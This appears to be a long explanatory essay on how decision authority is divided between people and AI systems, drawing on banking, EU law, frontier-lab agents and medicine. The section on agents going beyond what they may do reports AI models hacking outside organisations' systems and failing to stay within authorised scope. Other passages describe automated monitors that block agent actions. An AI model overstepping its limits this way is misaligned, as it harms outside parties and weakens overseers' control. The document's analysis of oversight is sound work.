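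The argument is weaker when everyone already agrees on the goal. For example, nobody needs an unconscious pilot's approval to keep the plane from hitting the ground.

### Who answers for a refusal?

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know why, dispute the facts and have someone correct any mistake. Software can produce an explanation, perhaps a clearer one than a loan officer's, but it can't be held responsible for the decision, so someone at the bank has to be. That person needs access to the evidence and the power to change the result, because just running the application through the same system again doesn't give the applicant an appeal.

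Appeals could make the bank's decisions worse if, for instance, officers give way to articulate applicants who later default. One reply is that applicants often have information the system lacks, such as that the unpaid debt on file belongs to someone with the same name. The bank can test this by tracking whether loans granted on appeal are repaid. Another reply is that people are owed a hearing from someone who must answer to them, even if hearings don't improve the average decision. Accuracy figures can't confirm or refute this claim, and anyone who cares only about outcomes will reject it.

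### What if one error repeats?

If 100 loan officers each decide 1,000 applications, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a rule in a way that spoils all her decisions, the expected number of spoiled decisions is 1,000. That number stays the same if one system with the same 1 per cent chance replaces them. But the chance of more than 5,000 spoiled decisions is below one in 1,000 with the officers, while the system has a one in 100 chance of spoiling all 100,000.

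Software can also repeat an error too fast for anyone to step in. Flemisch and colleagues cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which automated trading programs helped cause. The programs traded faster than people could manage, and their owners could copy a successful one without limit. Regulators introduced extra rules afterwards.

People's errors aren't fully independent either. Loan officers with the same training or prejudice make the same mistakes. A single system can do more damage before anyone finds a fault, but it is easier to repair afterwards, because correcting one program takes less time than retraining 100 people. How much this argument counts against the system depends on how quickly someone would notice the fault.

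### Can the bank take authority back?

Suppose the system has a 90 per cent chance of gaining the bank 1 unit a year for ten years, and a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that loses it 10 units a year. If the bank can return to its loan officers after one bad year, adopting the system is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 units on average. If it can't go back, adoption is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The ability to withdraw is therefore worth 9 units, although the bank would use it only one time in ten.

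That ability can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up, as the loan officers leave or lose their skill and the bank redesigns its records around the software. In this example, keeping some officers in practice is worthwhile if it costs less than 9 units.

Caution can also cause permanent losses. If a loan officer wrongly refuses a family a mortgage, they may never get another chance to buy the house. The argument is therefore a reason for the bank to make sure it can reverse any handover of decisions to AI, but only a weak reason to keep people making them.

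### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should stay in control of lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what control meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

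Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, someone is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic man may see that he ought to go outside and help an injured stranger, but his phobia stops him from acting on that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these two requirements to people and machines acting together.

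The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter to them, in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that haven't come up. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was detecting snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

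The bank can check tracking by changing one fact about an application at a time. Perhaps the system refuses many self-employed people because they tend to apply late at night, and late applicants defaulted more often in its training data. If it would approve the same application at noon, it fails the check because it is responding to the hour rather than the applicant's ability to repay. It also fails if the directors raise the acceptable risk from 17 to 23 per cent and its decisions don't change to match. A system could fail either check and still predict defaults better than the loan officers.

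Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. The programmers know the system's data includes few self-employed applicants, but they assume the loan officers will catch its mistakes. The officers know they must answer for refusals, but they believe the system works equally well for all applicants. No one both knows about the weakness and feels responsible for the refusals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

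The bank could close the gap by training the officers, or it could have them decide all applications from self-employed people. The second remedy resembles the paper's proposal to give automated cars separate lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, want a human operator to decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can also keep control from a distance and in advance, if they understand the weapon and restrict it to operations it can handle. They doubt that official procedures alone would give commanders that understanding, and they think current robotic systems cannot make the judgements that the laws of war demand.

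The account leaves open whose reasons matter. A lending system could track the reasons of the lender's shareholders very well and still treat applicants badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why she is to blame. Meeting both conditions allows someone to be held responsible for the system's conduct, but doesn't make that conduct good.

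### The case against a human final say

The experiments on human-AI teams found that when the AI is better than the person, letting the person overrule it makes results worse on average. In a hospital with 10,000 emergency patients a year, a veto that lowers accuracy from 97 to 96 per cent causes 100 more wrong decisions, and some of those patients may die. Their interests count as much as those of anyone who wants a human to decide. In the bank, the same kind of veto wastes money and denies loans to people who would have repaid them. Anyone who defends a veto on moral grounds alone should be willing to say how many extra mistakes they would accept to keep it.

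A human supervisor can also make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The first fatal collision between a highly automated test car and a pedestrian, in 2018, illustrates the danger. Uber operated the car with a safety driver on board, and Flemisch and colleagues report that the driver's complacency and the car's controllability were central to the investigation. People predictably become complacent when they have to watch a machine that rarely requires them to intervene.

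Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues more broadly that if people can't provide the oversight a policy demands, the policy creates a false sense of security and helps to legitimise poor systems. The bank could answer every complaint about its software by pointing out that an officer reviews each refusal, even if she spends only thirty seconds on it.

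The good replies to Elish and Green require changes to how organisations work. If an officer had no real chance to catch an error, responsibility for it should fall on whoever chose the system and gave her thirty seconds, as the tracing condition also implies. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using it and produce evidence that any human oversight works, and he wants the public to review that justification. His alternative therefore keeps people in authority, but over whether to adopt the system.

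The objection that a veto can make results worse is harder to answer. Where it does, and the harm is serious, the moral arguments seem too weak to justify giving someone a veto over every decision. But the bank's directors can set the acceptable risk, or switch the system off, without overruling it on individual loans.

### Single decisions, goals and withdrawal

"Final authority" can mean the last word on each decision, on the system's goals and limits, or on whether to keep using it. The four arguments support these three kinds of authority to different degrees.

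| Argument | Single decisions | Goals and limits | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill doesn't settle goals | Only if goals differ between cases | Strong | Moderate |
| People need someone to answer to them | Strong for appeals, weak for prior approval | Strong | Moderate |
| One error can repeat | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Authority may be hard to recover | Enough to keep people in practice | Strong | Strong |

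Having a person approve each decision in advance is a time-consuming way to make a bank answerable. Spending one minute on each of 100,000 applications takes about 1,670 hours, enough time to spend 50 minutes on each of 2,000 appeals.

Reviewing cases one at a time is also a poor way to find repeated errors. Suppose a fault lowers the approval rate for self-employed applicants from 60 to 50 per cent. An officer who sees ten of them would, on average, see five approvals instead of six, and couldn't tell that anything had changed. Someone who counted the results of 5,000 such applications would almost certainly notice. Appeals wouldn't replace that count, because refused applicants don't know how the bank treated similar people, and people don't appeal against loans they should not have received.

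Some single decisions still belong to a person. Whether a longer life is worth a drug's side effects is a question about the goal of treatment, so by the argument about goals the patient should decide, and the doctor has no special right to. Lethal force is an exception for a different reason. The victim of a wrongful attack can't appeal, which strengthens the case for requiring someone to take responsibility beforehand, as Asaro wants, provided that person has the time and information to judge.

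Authority over goals can become a formality. Directors who receive only the supplier's own reports can't know whether the system stays within the limits they set. They need independent tests, and a practical way to run the bank without the system while they wait for the results.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the providers of high-risk AI systems, who develop them, and the deployers, who use them. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

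- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The article requires a person to approve each decision only for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

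The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which partly answers Elish. A deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The law therefore covers withdrawing a system from use as well as single decisions. But neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, so Green's criticism still applies to the extent that a company could provide the training and the stop button without showing that its overseers improve anything.

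None of these duties is in force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

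A refused applicant already has some protection under Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

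Because of the word "solely", the bank might be able to avoid the rule by having an officer sign every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 22 may change. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin only once Parliament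 had agreed its own. The existing right remains in force until the two institutions adopt an amendment.

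## How is authority being divided with AI systems that lead whole tasks?

In most of the experiments described so far, an AI gives an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Some AI systems now take a task from a short request to a finished result, and AI companies use them heavily in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of this work the company's Claude models do.

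The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, then plan, build, test and deploy a solution by itself. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

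Leading in this sense means having initiative within a task. A person still supervises, but the definition doesn't specify what she has to approve. One AL4 agent might wait for her approval before anyone uses its code, while another might go ahead unless she stops it. AL5 adds both the choice of problem and the decision to deploy, although a company could hand over one without the other.

### How far to trust the 26 per cent

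According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 at the finest level of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that no standard method exists.

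A small error rate could change the figure a lot. Suppose Claude really led 20 per cent of the tasks, and the rater misclassified one task in ten. Out of 100 tasks, it would correctly count 18 of the 20 that Claude led and wrongly count 8 of the other 80, reporting 26 per cent. But with the same error rate, it would have reported at least 10 per cent in February, and the index was below 1 that month. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, a constant error rate can't explain the rise.

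The error rate may have changed, though, if there were few borderline tasks in February and many by August, when Claude was doing more of everything. The rise is therefore more believable than the exact figure. People could check the figure by rating a random sample of 200 tasks themselves, which would estimate the share to within about six percentage points.

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, the way it framed the questions and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. An index based on work records avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on staff estimating how much AI helps them.

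METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on internal data and interviews with researchers that Anthropic provided. METR found that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised another finding as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Although AI leads a quarter of the work, it evidently leads a smaller share of the most important work.

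Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that publishing what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions, but it reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government deciding whether AI should lead less of this work would have to trust METR's interpretation or demand its own access to the evidence.

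### What people still do

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開* (HPかわさき) reports that they tended to give Claude dull, low-risk or easily checked work and keep design and planning for themselves. That division was already shifting. By the study's measure of everyday use, design and planning rose from 1 to 10 per cent in six months, and building new features rose from 14 to 37 per cent.

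By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and human review had become the constraint on how fast the company could work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers at the software company described earlier face the same pressure, but Anthropic has also published figures on supervision by machines. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month.

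A second monitor reads transcripts afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week, or one or two in every 1,000, for more automated checks, and about 50 of these reach a person. People therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts through this channel. Staff also look at the work of the agents they use, but the authority to block most individual actions belongs to another machine. The number of blocked actions does not show how well that machine uses its authority, because it does not reveal how many harmful actions got through or how many of the blocked ones were sound.

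In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

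Anthropic's index measures how much of a task the AI carries out, while OpenAI's remark concerns who chooses the tasks. The two accounts don't conflict, because an AI could lead every task in a laboratory while people set all the priorities. In both, people keep authority over goals and give up initiative within tasks.

Like the bank's directors, the people who set research priorities need some information from outside the system they direct. An agent that dismisses an idea before they hear of it leaves them fewer options, so they should sometimes have a colleague repeat an experiment that the agents called a failure.

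### When agents go beyond what they may do

An instruction that limits an agent's scope does not remove its ability to act outside that scope. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

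Nobody had given these agents authority over other organisations' computers, but the limits on their authority did not stop them from taking initiative there. A company can instead restrict what an agent is able to do, for instance by running it on a machine with no internet access. Such barriers can fail or be set up wrongly, so a monitor that can stop the agent is also useful.

We can't tell from these cases how often agents exceed their scope, because we don't have a count of the tasks in which they stayed within it. But at this scale, even a very low rate matters. If agents made a billion decisions a month and one in a million was out of scope, they would make 1,000 out-of-scope decisions a month.

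OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was a use of human authority over a whole AI system. The company could make that decision because it tested the model before releasing it. Withdrawing a model is much harder once customers have built their work around it, and a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) can't recall the copies.

### Three arrangements in medicine

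Medicine offers clearer examples of who may decide what, because the law already reserves many decisions for licensed professionals. Three recent projects divide this authority differently. Google researchers tested a version of their medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients but leaves all advice to a doctor (Vedadi and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). In Sweden, the MASAI trial used AI to sort mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions.

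| | AMIE | MASAI | Utah's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The patient, after which the AI leads the interview | The screening programme | The patient, who asks for a renewal |
| Who decides | A doctor, working from the AI's draft | Radiologists decide whom to recall, and the AI's score determines how many of them look | The AI, or a doctor if the AI passes on the case |
| Who can reverse it | The doctor, before the patient receives any advice | A radiologist can recall a woman despite a low score | A doctor can change the prescription later, and the state can end the pilot |

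In Google's study, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. AMIE took each patient's history by text without giving individual medical advice, then drafted a summary, a likely diagnosis and a plan. A doctor could edit these drafts before approving them. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other doctors did the same task under the same ban on advice and with the same kind of supervision. Assessors rated AMIE's interviews and drafts more highly, and the final decisions were better too. Supervising AMIE took doctors less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

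This arrangement separates initiative from authority almost completely, but the test conditions favored AMIE. Clinicians don't normally interview a patient while withholding all advice, so the study probably understates their ability, as the researchers acknowledge. It also compared an AI and its supervisor with a clinician and a supervisor, which doesn't show how much the supervisor's approval added to AMIE's draft, or how often a tired doctor would approve a dangerous one.

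The evidence from MASAI is much stronger, because it comes from about 106,000 women in an ordinary screening programme, randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Radiologists in this group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. Cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next appointment were no more common in the AI group, which makes it less likely that the extra detections were just harmless growths or that using one reader for most scans let dangerous cancers through.

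At least one radiologist saw every scan in MASAI, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. It had authority over the radiologists' attention, like the X-ray model in the section on dividing up work. The trial therefore supports this arrangement, but not letting the software read low-risk scans alone. That might work equally well and would save more time, but it would need its own trial.

Utah went further by letting Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The system checks a patient's prescription history, asks about her health and can then send a renewal to the pharmacy. The pilot covers about 190 medicines for long-term conditions and excludes some of the riskiest, including opioid painkillers. According to Politico, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system decides alone. Doctronic had told the state that its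 treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, but this is the company's own figure and it doesn't measure agreement about renewals.

If doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the state could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 1.2 per cent. But like the short experiments described earlier, a review of this size would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, so the system's later decisions still need checking.

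### Sorting decisions by risk

Companies outside medicine face the same choice about many smaller decisions. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a research briefing based on about 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. Risk is how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to reverse.

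| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Automate, with a person watching for patterns | Set strict limits, and have people handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity | Let people experiment with AI and judge the results | People lead, with AI gathering information and options |

The briefing's main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telephone company that had more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. Its agents can upgrade a customer's plan, but under a rule that the company must never get a price wrong. An agent that manages the network's power use only makes recommendations, because the choice involves trade-offs between cost and reliability. One NZ tries each agent on a small group of customers first, and every agent has a named manager who answers for its results, such as the chief financial officer for an agent that reconciles accounts.

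By this scheme, prescription renewals have low ambiguity and high risk, while research priorities are high in both. The scheme is a sensible first way to sort tasks, and it explains why the Utah pilot is less strange than it sounds. But it doesn't account for how well the AI performs, so two renewal systems would get the same classification even if one made ten times as many errors. The interviews also show how executives describe their arrangements, which is weak evidence that the arrangements produce better decisions.

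A decision can also move between boxes without anyone noticing. One NZ's marketing staff started by asking agents for ideas they could discard, and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. According to the briefing, this takes the work from low risk to high. Someone has to watch for that change, because each step may look like a small convenience.

### Authority that shifts within one decision

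A hospital could also let authority pass back and forth between a person and an AI during a single case. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a system with four states. In the first, the person leads and the AI advises. In the second, the AI leads and acts unless the person objects. In the third, the two share the decision under agreed rules, and in the fourth, either can halt the process.

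Four kinds of event can change the state: the AI's predictions become better than the person's by a set margin, the case depends on context that the data don't capture, the possible harm exceeds a limit, or a legal or ethical rule requires a person. A log records who was leading at each point, what caused each change and what explanation the system gave. A timer forces a human review if one state lasts too long.

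The proposal also sets different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. For example, the AI might take the lead when its estimated accuracy is five percentage points above the doctor's and keep it until the advantage falls below two. With a single threshold at five, an estimate that wavered between four and six would pass the lead back and forth, making it hard to keep track of who was in charge.

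The log would be useful whether or not the rest works, because after an accident it would show who had authority at the time. The shifts in authority are harder to defend. The preprint derives ten testable predictions from the scheme but has no results for them yet. Comparing the AI's accuracy with the doctor's on the case at hand, which is the problem learning to defer tries to solve, requires a good record of both. Each handover also takes attention. The preprint cites 1995 research in which pilots lost track of which mode their automation was in, and a doctor called back mid-case would have the same difficulty.

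The opening example in *Human–AI Handovers* points towards a simpler remedy, a hardware lock that would have protected patients no matter who was leading. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. Earlier models had hardware locks that blocked dangerous settings, but the designers of this one relied on software, and the operators got no sign that anything was wrong. The paper presents this partly as a failed handover, though it grants that removing the locks was the main fault.

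### Conditions for handing over a domain

Most organisations would find it easier to move authority one domain at a time and keep the arrangement fixed within each case. A hospital considering whether to let an AI system renew prescriptions on its own could set conditions beforehand.

**The AI has done better than both the person and the team.** If doctors using the AI make better decisions than the AI does alone, the hospital should keep the doctors involved. If they make worse ones, requiring their approval makes patients' care worse. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult published cases in which an AI system from a Microsoft-affiliated group diagnosed at least 80 per cent correctly and 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them search the internet or consult colleagues, so a hospital would still need to compare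 the system with its own doctors working as they normally do.

The test must also match the length and kind of work the AI will lead. Margondai and colleagues cite an older comparison on research engineering tasks, in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved a great deal since, but results on short tasks still don't show who should lead long ones.

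Small advantages take many cases to confirm. If the team gets 90 per cent of decisions right and the AI alone gets 92, a trial needs about 3,200 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few hospitals could run a trial that large for every domain, so most would have to pool their results or accept evidence from similar hospitals.

**The errors are tolerable and mostly reversible.** The comparison should weigh mistakes by the harm they do, as in the overdose example. Where an error is unacceptable, a fixed limit like One NZ's rule on prices is safer than relying on good average performance. The hospital could let the system renew a prescription at the same dose but never increase it.

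A patient whose kidneys are getting worse may fall ill weeks after an AI system renews her prescription, and her doctor may not connect the two. If a fault takes 60 days to find, it can affect up to 12,000 renewals when the system handles 200 a day, compared with up to 1,200 when it handles 20. A hospital should therefore begin with a small group of patients, even after a successful trial, and limit the number of cases until it knows how quickly it can find a fault.

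The checks continue because the patients, the medicines and the software will all change. The simplest rule is to return the system, after each major update, to the stage at which doctors review its first prescription renewals. Between updates, doctors can check a random sample of renewals without first seeing the system's answers.

**The condition for taking authority back is written down.** Without a written condition, the staff will argue about whether a bad month was bad luck, and the people who chose the system will have a motive to think it was. For example, if doctors check 100 renewals a month and normally find one error, the rule might be to suspend the system if they find four or more.

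| True error rate | Chance of suspension in any month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 74% |

Chance seldom triggers the rule, and it would probably detect a large deterioration within two months. It is poor at detecting an error rate that has only doubled. To detect that, the hospital would need a larger sample or a running total over several months. Dangerous errors need a stricter rule that pauses the system after a single case while someone investigates.

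Suspending an AI system also requires people who can do the work without it, and the Polish colonoscopy study described earlier shows how hard it is to tell whether they still can. Doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after their centres introduced it. A hospital that had promised to act below 25 per cent would have had to do so. But other researchers, according to Margondai and colleagues, object that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures did not fall significantly. A drop like this should lead first to practice and a better test, because withdrawing the AI at once would leave patients with the doctors whose skill was in doubt.

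Whoever applies the rule should not gain from keeping the system. In Utah the state can end the pilot, which is better than leaving that decision to Doctronic alone, provided the state gets its figures from someone other than the company.

These conditions are harder to meet in AI research. A flawed experiment may mislead later work for months before anyone finds the flaw, and companies keep much of the evidence to themselves. Anthropic's index would help with continued checking if the company publishes it regularly, as it plans to. But a rise from 26 to 50 per cent would show only that Claude was leading more of the work. To decide whether Claude should lead more, the company would also need to know whether those projects went better than the ones people led, and when to give some of them back to people.
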